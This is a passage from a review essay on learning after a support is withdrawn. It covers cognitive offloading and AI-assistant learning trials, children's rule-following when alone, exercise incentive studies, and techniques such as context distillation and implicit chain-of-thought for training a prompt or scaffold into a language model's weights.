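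GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini differ in much more than skill. A fairer comparison would give a single model the same prompt before and after training on a task, much as the 2001 experiment followed apprentices as they improved.

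## Experiments on when people learn from an aid and when they keep relying on it

Unlike learners in a tutoring experiment, people who use everyday aids such as calendars, navigation apps and chatbots decide for themselves how much help to get. They can use an aid for years without learning to do what it does for them. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) reviewed research on what leads people to offload mental work and how offloading affects their thinking. It defined offloading broadly enough to include tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Its proposed explanation gives a large role to metacognition, which includes people's beliefs about how well they remember and reason.

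### Too many reminders

*Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) describes a task Gilbert designed to measure how people choose between an aid and their own memory. A player drags numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, but must remember to drag a few of them elsewhere, such as number 3 to the top. She can keep this in mind, or she can move circle 3 next to the top edge at the start, so that its position reminds her when its turn comes. People use the same kind of reminder when they leave an umbrella by the front door so they won't forget it.

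In a later version, players earn points for each special circle they remember, but fewer points if they use reminders. Suppose a player remembers 55% of the special circles unaided and all of them with reminders. If each circle is worth 10 points without reminders, she earns an average of 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 points per circle unaided, so she should turn down reminders when they offer 5 points per circle and accept them at 6. Her break-even offer is 5.5, and if she accepts reminders at 4 points, she loses an average of 1.5 points per circle. A player who remembers 80% unaided has a break-even offer of 8. Because the researchers calculate this figure for each person, they don't count someone with a poor memory as biased just because she uses a lot of reminders.

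People generally use more reminders than would earn them the most points, and the size of a person's bias is stable over time. They overuse reminders partly because they often underestimate how much they will remember. In one experiment, people's predictions of their memory performance helped explain how many reminders they set, even though those predictions were unrelated to how well they actually remembered (*r* = −.01).

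Gilbert and colleagues note that even overconfident people use too many reminders, so low confidence can't be the whole explanation. Some people seem to be avoiding effort. Chhavi Sachdeva and Gilbert tested this in 2020 by paying one group according to their score, which gave them a reason to try harder, and another a flat fee. The bias toward reminders was smaller in the group paid by score, but it did not disappear.

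Using an aid can also become a habit. In 2016, Benjamin Storm, Sean Stone and Aaron Benjamin gave people hard trivia questions, which some answered with Google and others from memory. Everyone then got easier questions and could choose whether to use Google. According to PsyBlog's *What The Internet Is Doing To Human Memory*, 30% of those who had used Google earlier didn't try to answer any of the easier questions from memory.

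The habit may be fairly easy to correct. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026) reports that people made better choices after only five practice trials in which they predicted their own performance, though earlier training of this kind had given mixed results.

But the "best" choice in Gilbert's task is the one that earns the most points that day, without counting anything a player might gain later by exercising her memory. The task helps explain why people keep using an aid, but other experiments are needed to measure what they lose by relying on it.

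### What people remember without the aid

In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) had 172 students copy arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet. The students could switch between the original and their copy as often as they liked, but could never see both at once. Looking back at the original repeatedly counted as offloading. The original took two seconds to appear for half of the students and appeared instantly for the rest. Students with the delay looked at the original 2.3 times per arrangement, compared with 3.6 for those with instant access. They took 55 seconds instead of 49, even without counting the delays, but in a surprise test at the end they put 7.1 of the 12 pictures in the right place, compared with 5.9 for the other group.

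The students who had to wait might have spent those two seconds rehearsing, so the researchers ran another experiment that controlled offloading directly. Some students could work as they liked, while others had to look back after every picture. The researchers also told half of each group that a memory test was coming. The table shows how many of the 12 pictures the students later put in the right place.

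| | Surprise test | Expected test |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose how often to look | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| Forced to look back after every picture | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Students who had to look back every time remembered very little, unless they knew they would be tested. Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that offloading freed mental capacity, which the students who expected a test then used for memorizing. A simpler explanation is that these students spent longer on each arrangement, about 45 seconds compared with 35 for the others. Either way, people can use an aid heavily and still learn if they are trying to.

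The warning had a less consistent effect on students who could choose how to work. In an experiment with arrangements of eight pictures, students who expected a test looked back less often and remembered about one more picture. In the experiment shown in the table, the warning did not significantly change how often students looked back or how much they remembered.

*Google Effects on Memory* (2011), by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner, tested how expecting to have an aid later affects memory. People typed trivia statements into a computer, and those who thought it would save the statements recalled fewer of them than those who thought it would erase them. In another experiment, people were slower to name the colour of computer-related words after hard questions than after easy ones, supposedly because the hard questions made them think of the internet.

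Colin Camerer and colleagues could not reproduce the colour-naming result in a large replication project in 2018, and this failure has damaged the whole paper's reputation. But the result about saving is the one that matters for internalization. Schooler and Storm replicated it in 2021, though only when people had reason to think that the computer saved reliably.

In research on navigation aids, too, the firmest results concern what people fail to learn. In 2006, Stefan Münzer and colleagues had visitors find their way around a zoo with either a map or a device that gave directions. Those with the device remembered the route fairly well but knew little about the zoo's layout, while those with the map did better on both. People using a map have to work out where they are and which way to turn, while the device does this for its users.

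In 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot made the stronger claim that habitual use of satellite navigation weakens people's general ability to find their way. Among 50 drivers, those who had used it more had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later and found a steeper decline in those who had used it more in the meantime. The follow-up group was very small, and the researchers did not randomly assign drivers to use the device. The claim may be true, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that people learn less about a place when a device guides them through it.

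### Trials with AI assistants

An AI assistant can take over much more of a task than a reminder can, and its effect is easy to overestimate. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that students' marks can be much higher on assignments done with AI than in supervised exams, but that exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes. Trials that randomly assign people to work with or without an assistant, and then test everyone without one, provide better evidence.

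In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school reviewed mathematics in four sessions. In each session they practised problems and then took an exam without help. All the pupils could use their notes and textbook while practising. One group also had an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, another had a version instructed to give hints and withhold the answer, and a third had neither.

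In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and half of them could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Half of the participants had an assistant with access to the answers, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

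The table compares each group that used AI with the group that didn't.

| Trial | While practising | Afterwards, with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chat | Grades 48% higher | Grades 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, hints | Grades 127% higher | Most of that loss disappeared |
| Shen and Tamkin | About 23 minutes against 25 (not a significant difference) | About 50% against 65% on the quiz |
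| Liu and colleagues, fractions 1 | More problems solved | 57% solved against 74% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions 2 | More problems solved | 71% solved against 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | More problems solved | 76% solved against 89% |

Pupils with the hint-giving assistant (second row) got practice grades more than twice as high as those of pupils without AI, but did no better in the exam. The hints prevented most of the harm, but they don't seem to have taught more than the textbook did. Performance with an aid can therefore be a very poor guide to what someone has learned. Pupils who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where some of the researchers work.

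The two assistants differed in more than the hints. The hint-giving one also had the correct solutions and advice from teachers in its instructions, whereas the ordinary one had to solve the problems itself and sometimes got them wrong. The comparison therefore shows that an assistant's design matters, but not which part of the design made the difference.

Among the programmers, the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Those without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which plausibly explains why they learned more. Shen and Tamkin describe the overall difference as 17%, though 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is closer to 15%. *(Im)Paired Programming* (July 2026) reports a similar result for coding agents, which do more of the work than a chat assistant. According to its title, the agents "improve productivity but harm understanding".

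The first fractions experiment probably overestimates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with the AI assistant could solve that many without knowing any fractions. This rule and an attention check together removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone beforehand without AI and based exclusions on that test. The performance gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

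Participants in online experiments may also cheat. Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use other AI tools, but in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter did so in the next pilot despite clearer instructions, and the researchers eventually moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. If some people in Liu and colleagues' comparison group had secret help, that group's scores would be too high.

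Both of the 2026 trials also compared different ways of using an assistant. Twelve of Shen and Tamkin's programmers, who mostly left the writing or debugging to the AI, averaged below 40% on the quiz. Another twelve asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and their subgroups averaged 65% or more. The seven who asked only about concepts also finished fairly quickly, in 22 minutes. In the second fractions experiment, people who said they mainly asked for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems alone, while those who asked for hints solved 76%.

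People chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so this result may not mean that asking better questions prevents the harm. In the fractions experiment, people who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group that never had it. The two groups did much the same work, so the difference probably comes from the kind of people who ignore an assistant. A similar difference between people could explain why those who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

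These experiments don't show that people lost a skill they once had. The programmers were new to Trio, so those with AI had learned less of it. In the fractions experiments, 15 minutes with a chatbot is unlikely to have made anyone forget how to multiply fractions. More likely, people who had copied answers were out of practice with the problems or less willing to try. They skipped more of the final problems in all three of Liu and colleagues' experiments, though not significantly more in the second. Everyone took the test immediately, so the effect might have worn off by the next day.

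Some trials found that AI helped people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a trial with 274 people, those who saw worked solutions written by ChatGPT improved by 17% on mathematics problems, against about 2% for those who got no help. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor in Schools Can Improve Learning Outcomes* (2024) replaced ordinary English homework with interactive sessions in four high-school classes, and pupils who had the sessions gained more in grammar.

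### When learning to do without an aid is likely

Learning to do without an aid takes effort now and may save some later. Suppose a programmer spends 20 seconds looking up a command each time she needs it, and could recall it in 2 seconds if she spent five minutes learning it. She would save 18 seconds per use, so she would recover the five minutes after 17 uses. If an assistant supplies the command in 2 seconds, learning it saves her no time. But if the assistant is unavailable one time in twenty, and not knowing the command then delays her by ten minutes, learning it saves her about 30 seconds per use on average, and she recovers the five minutes after about ten uses.

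In general, learning a skill saves time overall when *n*(*t* + *pm*) > *L*. Here *n* is the number of times a person will need the skill, *t* is the time saved each time by not using the aid, *p* is the chance that the aid is missing, *m* is the time lost when it is, and *L* is the time it takes to learn. A fast aid makes *t* small and a reliable one makes *p* small, so an aid that is both removes most of the reason to learn. People don't do this calculation, and they learn many things without meaning to, so the formula only describes when they have a reason to make an effort.

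The best-supported condition is that the learner expects to be without the aid. Experimenters have varied this expectation at random, by announcing a test or by saying that a computer would erase what people typed, and it improved memory in several cases. It didn't in all of them, as the students who could choose how often to look back showed. These experiments also measured memory for pictures and facts, so it is an inference that the same holds for skills such as programming. The expectation seems to matter more than the absence itself, since removing an assistant without warning gives nobody a reason to prepare. (Whether agents trained with full support come to depend on it is a separate question, because they don't choose how hard to study.)

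It also helps if the learner has to produce the step that the aid could have supplied. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke showed in 2006 that students who tried to recall a passage remembered more of it a week later than students who reread it. The picture-copying experiments and the zoo study fit this pattern. Bastani and colleagues' hint-giving assistant is weaker evidence because its instructions also differed in other ways, and the evidence from programmers who asked questions is only correlational.

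Beginners often learn more from studying worked examples than from solving problems, probably because they have to see how a step works before they benefit much from producing it themselves.

Another condition is that the aid shows its method. A worked solution and an abacus both do this, but a device that says "turn left" gives only the result. The trial of ChatGPT's worked solutions is consistent with this condition but doesn't test it, because the comparison group got no help, not even the answers. A direct test would give two groups the same answers, show only one group the steps, and then test both without help. Until someone runs that test, this condition is mostly an inference from the research on worked examples.

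The idea that frequent use favours learning is also an inference, drawn from the calculation above. Children who master the mental abacus practise for years, but they also have teachers who insist on it. None of these experiments compared people told they would need a skill hundreds of times with people told they would need it once. Frequent use may even hinder learning when the aid is always available, because each use strengthens the habit of relying on it.

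## Studies of whether rules and habits last after enforcement ends

People who can do something may still stop once nobody makes them. Tidying up toys and going to a gym take little skill, so whether people continue after the pressure ends depends mostly on their self-regulation and what they want. Psychologists have watched toddlers in the minutes after their mothers left the room, and economists have tracked adults for months or years after payments for exercise stopped.

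### Children alone with a rule

*The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001) followed 108 children from 14 to 45 months of age. In one task, the mother asked her child to put away many toys. In another, she told the child not to touch attractive toys on a shelf within easy reach.

The researchers distinguished two kinds of obedience. In "committed compliance", the child seems to adopt the mother's aim. The child moves from one pile of toys to the next without prompting, or looks at the forbidden toys, says "no touch" and turns away. In "situational compliance", the child cooperates half-heartedly and the mother has to keep intervening.

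The mother then went into the next room. When the child was 33 and 45 months old, the mother asked her to finish tidying alone, and the researchers watched for five minutes. At every age, the child also spent eight minutes near the forbidden toys without her mother, and for one of those minutes an unfamiliar woman came in and played with the toys. This is a withdrawal test for conduct, in which the scaffold is the mother's supervision.

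Children who showed more committed compliance tended to follow the rules better when alone. Twelve of the 24 correlations were statistically significant, and some held over time. For example, committed compliance at 22 months correlated .37 with not touching the toys at 33 months. Situational compliance had no significant positive correlations with following the rules when alone, and two negative ones. So of two children who obey equally often in front of their mothers, the one who obeys willingly is somewhat more likely to keep obeying when her mother leaves.

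But children who willingly obeyed the rule not to touch the toys were not especially likely to tidy willingly, and each kind of willingness mainly predicted the matching behaviour when the child was alone. The children seem to have absorbed particular demands more than a general readiness to do what their mothers wanted. Meichenbaum and Goodman's self-instruction training had similarly narrow effects, since the children who received it slowed down on tests but not measurably in class.

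These correlations don't show that willing obedience causes a child to internalize a rule. Kochanska and colleagues ruled out one alternative, because the links remained after they controlled for how forcefully the mothers used their power. But they did not control for temperament, although they had measured it. Fearful children, and children who were good at holding back an impulse, showed more committed compliance with the prohibition. Because of her temperament, such a child may leave the toys alone whether or not her mother is there, even if she has not adopted her mother's rule.

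Temperament is a less likely explanation for the tidying results, because it had little relation to committed compliance in that task. But the researchers could not control for how much each child enjoyed tidying. They also counted only eager tidying as internalization, so they recorded nearly the same behaviour twice, first with the mother in the room and then without her.

The mother had also just repeated the rule and was only behind a door. *Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* describes a harder test, in which an experimenter leaves a four-year-old alone for three minutes with a guessing game the child can't win without cheating. Even there, the child knows an adult will be back soon.

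Willing obedience might last because it changes how children see themselves. Kochanska tested this in *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization* with 74 children, interviewing them at 56 months about how they saw themselves. The results fit the explanation only for boys and only for prohibitions, so it needs a larger study before anyone relies on it.

All these studies rely on observers to judge a child's motive from her behaviour, which *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* acknowledges can be hard. Researchers can also ask older children and adults about their motives.

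### From outside pressure to endorsed values

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan made these motives central to self-determination theory, which arranges people's reasons for doing something on a scale from outside pressure to full endorsement. In 1989, Ryan and James Connell turned the scale into a questionnaire for schoolchildren. Pupils rate how true each reason is of them, from 1 to 4. The researchers average the ratings for each kind of reason, then combine the averages using the weights below.

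| Kind of reason | Why a pupil might do homework | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| External | She'll get into trouble if she doesn't | −2 |
| Introjected | She'll feel bad about herself if she doesn't | −1 |
| Identified | She wants to understand the subject | +1 |
| Intrinsic | It's fun | +2 |

A pupil who averages 4, 3, 2 and 1 on these rows scores −8 − 3 + 2 + 2 = −7, and one who averages 1, 2, 4 and 3 scores +6. Deci and Ryan add an "integrated" stage, in which a value fits with the person's other values, but it is hard to distinguish by questionnaire from the identified stage before it. In their theory, internalization is movement from external reasons toward identified and integrated ones. Intrinsic motivation is at the end of the scale, but it doesn't require internalization because the person already enjoys the activity.

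The introjected stage matters most for interpreting withdrawal tests. A pupil at this stage does her homework when nobody is watching because she now enforces the rule herself, through guilt. She would pass the test without thinking that homework is worth doing.

Deci and colleagues tried to separate these cases in a 1994 experiment with a dull task, pressing a key whenever a dot appeared on a screen. They varied whether people got a reason for the task, an acknowledgement that it was boring, and wording that suggested a choice. People who got at least two of these spent more time on the task later, when they were free to stop. In those groups, the people who continued longest also tended to find the task more worthwhile. In the other groups, they tended to find it less worthwhile, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that they continued because of inner pressure.

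The combined score is a crude summary, though. A pupil who rates every reason 4 and a pupil who rates every reason 1 both score zero, although the first has much stronger reasons. Some psychologists also doubt that the kinds of reason form a single scale, and people may report the motive they think they should have.

### Rewards and later interest

Self-determination theory also predicts that a reward can weaken interest, because people start to feel that they are acting for the reward. In a 1973 experiment by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett, some preschoolers who liked drawing agreed to draw for a certificate. A week or two later, they spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received no certificate or an unexpected one.

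In 1999, Deci, Ryan and Richard Koestner combined 128 experiments on this effect. Many measured how long people chose to continue an activity after the reward ended. Expected prizes and money reduced that time by roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, depending on what people had to do to earn them. Unexpected rewards did not detectably reduce it, and praise increased it, though not for children.

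Judy Cameron, David Pierce and Robert Eisenberger objected that this result was too narrow to support a general warning against rewards. An earlier meta-analysis by Cameron and Pierce had found little harm overall, partly because it included dull tasks, where people have little interest to lose. Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko reported in 2001 that rewards for dull tasks increased the time people later spent on them. Deci and colleagues had good reason to analyse interesting tasks separately, but parents and employers mostly offer rewards for things people don't already want to do. Many of the experiments also lasted a single session, and someone who stopped drawing when the prizes ended may have been only temporarily bored or disappointed.

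### Paying students to use a gym

*Incentives to Exercise* (Charness and Gneezy, 2009) tested whether paying people to exercise weakens their interest in it or builds a habit. The first study used 120 University of Chicago students whose fees already covered gym access. One group got $25 for going to the gym once in a week. Another got the $25 and then $100 for going eight more times over four weeks. A control group received no payment for exercise.

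In the seven weeks after the payments ended, students in the eight-visit group averaged 1.24 visits a week, up from 0.60 before the study. The control group's average fell from 0.59 to 0.56, and the one-visit group's hardly changed.

In the second study, at the University of California, San Diego, every group received $175 for attending three health checks, so extra money couldn't explain a difference between them. Students who also had to visit the gym eight times in a month went from an average of 0.52 gym visits a week beforehand to 1.46 in the 13 weeks afterward. The control group's average rose less, from 0.81 to 1.10.

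All of the lasting gain came from students who had previously gone less than once a week. About half of them became regular visitors (12 of 27 in Chicago and 26 of 49 in San Diego). Students who already went regularly went slightly less often afterward than before. In San Diego, the regulars in the other groups were going more often by then, so payment may have weakened the paid regulars' interest, as Deci and Ryan would predict. But the paid group had only 11 regulars, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

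### Commitment contracts and larger trials

*Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise* (Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, 2012) describes a similar experiment with 1,000 employees of a large American company. For four weeks, the treatment group could earn $10 per visit to the company gym, up to three visits a week. The share of employees who went in a given week roughly doubled from about 20%.

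When the payments ended, the researchers offered about half of the paid employees a commitment contract. Employees could put up any amount of their own money, which would go to charity if they went more than 14 days without a visit during the next eight weeks. Only 12% signed one, putting up $58 on average, and 63% of those who signed kept to it.

The third and largest trial, described in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Katherine Milkman and colleagues, 2021), compared 54 four-week programmes among 61,293 members of an American gym chain. The most successful programme gave members a tiny reward for returning after a missed workout. Ventura Breeze's *Physical activity* reports that the researchers kept counting visits for ten weeks after the programmes ended.

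The table shows gains relative to the control groups. Royer and colleagues calculated the figures for the students.

| Trial | During the programme | Afterward | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Gneezy, eight visits | 1.2 more visits a week | 0.59 more visits a week | 7 and 13 weeks |
| Royer and colleagues, payment only | 18 points more went each week | 3 points more in weeks 5–13, then no significant gain | To week 52 |
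| Royer and colleagues, payment and contract offer | 20 points more went each week | 9 points more while contracts ran, then attendance about 25% above control | To week 52 |
| Megastudy | 45% of programmes raised visits, by 9–27% | 8% of programmes had a measurable effect | 10 weeks |

The contracts were a new form of enforcement, so the nine-point gain in weeks 5 to 13 isn't evidence that any effect lasted without enforcement. That can be tested in this group only from week 14. Attendance was still higher than in the control group a year after the payments, and Royer and colleagues report effects several years later in the published version of their paper.

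The effect is surprisingly large, given that seven in eight people turned down the offer. Royer and colleagues suggest that the offer may have led some employees to make similar commitments of their own, or that the contracts kept people exercising long enough to form a habit. The American Economic Association's *When do financial incentives lead to healthy habits?* (2016) calls the link between commitment and habit "not totally clear". Among employees who had not been gym members before, the difference between the two paid groups was no longer statistically significant after week 13.

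The megastudy is the best guide to how often a short programme has a lasting effect, because it covered 54 of them. About four (8%) showed a lasting gain, but chance alone would produce one or two apparent gains in that many tests. Others may have had lasting effects too small to detect, since even the gains during the programmes were modest.

### What remained after the payments

Charness and Gneezy's students kept about half of their gain. Royer and colleagues calculate that students in a similar experiment by Dan Acland and Matthew Levy kept about a fifth (0.26 of 1.2 visits), as did the employees who got payment alone (0.11 of 0.56). Most of the loss came quickly. Among those employees, only a quarter of the increase remained in the first month after payments ended, and most of that was gone by the second. In San Diego, attendance dropped sharply in the first week and then stayed nearly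 level.

A sharp drop followed by a plateau suggests that most people gave up the routine and some kept it. If the habit had faded in everyone, attendance would have declined more steadily. The company's figures fit the first explanation. The payments brought in 15 to 20% of the employees who had not been members, and 3 to 4% were still coming a year later because of the payments.

What remained may not have been a habit, because eight visits is very little repetition. In a 2010 study by Phillippa Lally and colleagues, volunteers repeated a simple daily action, which typically took about 66 days to become automatic. Charness and Gneezy's students also left many of their visits until late in the month, which is a poor way to establish a routine.

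A change in the employees' situation explains the company's results better. Payment alone had a lasting effect only on employees who had not been gym members before. To earn the money, they had to join the gym and complete an hour-long assessment, and those who stayed members paid a fee from every paycheck whether they exercised or not. Existing members had already done all this, and by the second month after the payments ended they were going no more often than the control group.

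This explanation works less well for the students, who all had access to the gym already. If getting started were the only obstacle, paying them for one visit should have helped nearly as much as paying them for eight. But a student may need several visits to learn to use the machines or find someone to go with, so their situation could have changed too.

These trials compared gym visits, not people's reasons for going, so we don't know whether anyone came to value exercise more. Researchers could give participants a questionnaire like Ryan and Connell's before the payments and again months later. They could also see what participants do when their usual gym closes, since people who value exercise should look for another place to do it, while a habit tied to one gym should weaken. Summer vacation would have been a natural test of this kind, but Charness and Gneezy had permission to collect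 attendance records only until the end of the academic year.

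## How a prompt or scaffold is trained into a model's weights

A language model keeps nothing from a scaffold unless developers train the model, whereas people whom economists paid to exercise could keep exercising after the payments stopped. Developers can fine-tune the model on work done with the scaffold, train it to match a copy of itself that has the scaffold, or use reinforcement learning while gradually withdrawing the scaffold.

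### Fine-tuning on work done with the scaffold

In the simplest procedure, the developer runs the agent on many tasks with the scaffold and keeps the successful trajectories. The developer then deletes the scaffold's text from each one, leaving the task, the agent's actions and their results, and fine-tunes the model on what remains. If the scaffold was a checklist with an instruction to read each file before editing it, the training examples would show the agent reading files first without that instruction in its context.

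Training a scaffold into a model's weights can fail when the scaffold supplies more than text. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on working out which chemicals react to make a given molecule. The model solved 12% of the test problems with only a command line and 38% with a harness built for the task. After fine-tuning on its own attempts inside the harness, it still solved only 12% without the harness. After fine-tuning on attempts inside the harness by a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 3% without the harness. It had learned to call tools that were no longer available, and often kept trying until it ran out of turns.

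The researchers got better results by translating the harness into steps the small model could take without it. The small model proposed one step at a time, using only the command line. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each step with guidance adapted from the harness, then either accepted it or replaced it with the smallest correction that would work on the command line. Only the resulting step entered the trajectory. After fine-tuning on these trajectories, the small model solved 30% of the problems without a reviewer or the harness.

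The stronger model's own ability does not seem to explain the gain. The trained model solved only 11% of problems when GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the steps without the guidance, and 15% when GPT-5.6 Sol had the correct answers instead. These figures come from single runs on 100 problems, so the gap between 11% and 15% means little, but the 30% reached with the guidance is well above both. Across this task and two others, on spreadsheets and simulated apps, the model's average success without the harness rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model with the harness.

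### Matching a model that has the prompt

Context distillation uses the model's probabilities as well as its finished text. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to replace a long prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. Fine-tuning the model on the prompt itself would have had a different effect. A model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list only learns that such lists are likely to appear, so it doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text.

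Researchers wanted a model to behave as if it had just read a set of conversations, without having them in its prompt. They trained a copy without the prompt to assign the same probabilities to text as the original model did with the prompt. The copy did about as well as the prompted model on many of their tests, though people who chatted with both preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time.

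A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and it gives every possible next token a probability. The training program compares the student's probabilities, *p*, with the teacher's, *q*, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*i*) ln(*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*))

The sum runs over all possible tokens *i*. The result, measured in nats, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

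In the original method, the student learned from text that it hadn't written. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, had the student write its own answer instead, which is what "on-policy" means. Their procedure, published in February 2026, works like this:

1. The student reads a task *x*, without the prompt *c*, and writes an answer *y*.
2. The teacher reads the prompt, the task and the student's answer, and gives its own probabilities for each token position in that answer.
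3. The training program averages KL(student without *c* ‖ teacher with *c*) over all positions in the answer.
4. It adjusts the student's weights to reduce that average, then repeats the process with new tasks.

Suppose the prompt tells an agent to restate its goal before acting. With the prompt, the model does so with probability 0.9, and without it, 0.2. If we treat restating the goal as a single choice, the divergence before training is

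0.2 ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) ≈ 1.36 nats.

If training raises the student's probability from 0.2 to 0.85, the divergence falls to

0.85 ln(0.85/0.9) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.1) ≈ 0.012 nats.

The student now restates its goal almost as often as the teacher, without having the instruction.

Training on the student's own answers matters because a student makes mistakes that its teacher rarely makes. At first, this student forgets to restate its goal in 80% of its attempts. If it learned from the teacher's text, only 10% of the examples would show how to continue after forgetting. When it trains on its own attempts, it gets the teacher's probabilities in the situations where it tends to go wrong.

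The order of the two models in the formula also matters. With the student first, the penalty is large when the student does something the teacher would almost never do, and small when it drops something the teacher does only rarely. A student that always restated its goal would receive a penalty of only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats. With the teacher first, as in the 2021 method, the same student's penalty would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to something the teacher does 10% of the time.

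This loss doesn't constrain what the trained student does when it has the prompt, because training never runs the student with the instruction in its context. The 0.9 comes from the teacher, whose weights stay frozen. Only a reintroduction test can show whether a student that scores 0.012 will restate its goal 90% of the time when it gets the prompt back, restate it twice, or ignore the instruction.

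The table shows some of Ye, Dong and colleagues' results as percentages of correct answers or games won. The "notes" are advice that a model wrote after reviewing its earlier attempts. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes.

| Distilled text | Student | Before, without text | Before, with text | After older distillation | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical prompt | Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
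| Safety prompt | Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Maths notes | Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Sokoban notes | Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

In every row, the trained student did better without the text than the untrained model did with it, which is surprising for a method based on imitation. The researchers point out that the student trained on problems the untrained model had never seen. For the maths and games, they saved a version of the student every two training steps and reported the one that scored highest on the test, which makes the trained models look somewhat better than they are.

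On-policy training was usually better than the older method, and it did less damage to other abilities. It worked much less well when the teacher's weights changed along with the student's. On Sokoban, the student reached 18.8% with a changing teacher and 53.9% with a fixed one, probably because a changing teacher gave it an inconsistent target to learn from.

### Taking away the written steps

A model's context includes its own earlier steps, so written reasoning can also be a scaffold. In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) had a teacher model add numbers of up to eight digits by writing out the working, then trained a student model to produce only the final answer. The student's accuracy without working rose from 0% to 95%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with both the working and the bare answers, reached 72% at best, so practice alone doesn't explain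 the student's improvement.

Snell and colleagues also distilled task instructions. On ten language tasks, a student that saw only the input improved from 9.0 to 34.7 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers, while the teacher, which also saw the instructions, scored 43.4. By the measure introduced for withdrawal tests, the student gained three quarters of what the instructions had added.

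The researchers then tested whether new training could overwrite earlier training. They trained a model to link four tasks with four index numbers, then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. When each number came with only one kind of text, the model largely ignored the numbers and chose the task from the text. When each number came with a mix of texts, the model mostly followed the new numbering. New training could therefore overwrite the old link, but only when the kind of text didn't also indicate the task.

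In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) gradually removed the written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), from a model's training. To multiply 12 by 34, the model first learned to write 48 + 360 and then 408, with the digits of each number reversed to make the task easier. The researchers then deleted the first token of the working, continued training, and repeated this until the model had to go straight from the question to the answer.

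With this method, GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, multiplied nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy and no written steps. The same model trained only on questions and answers got none right. The method worked less well on school word problems. Mistral 7B solved 68% with written steps, 51% after the steps were removed, and 38% if it had never trained with them. Phi-3 kept almost none of the benefit, solving 74%, 31% and 28% in the same three conditions.

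This procedure is a form of fading, and the researchers tested how its speed affected the results. On seven-digit multiplication, deleting 16 tokens per pass through the training data worked worse than deleting 8. This is more direct evidence for gradual withdrawal than the studies of children provided, though it comes from one small model and one task.

*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) described an earlier method, which trained a model to predict the internal states of a teacher that was writing out its reasoning. Deng and colleagues' simpler method did not specify what should happen inside the model. Because the trained model no longer wrote out the steps, researchers later had to reverse-engineer one to find out what had replaced them, and they recovered only part of it. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that the model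 had learned to combine information from digits far apart in the question, which multiplication requires and ordinary training had failed to teach.

### Withdrawing the scaffold during reinforcement learning

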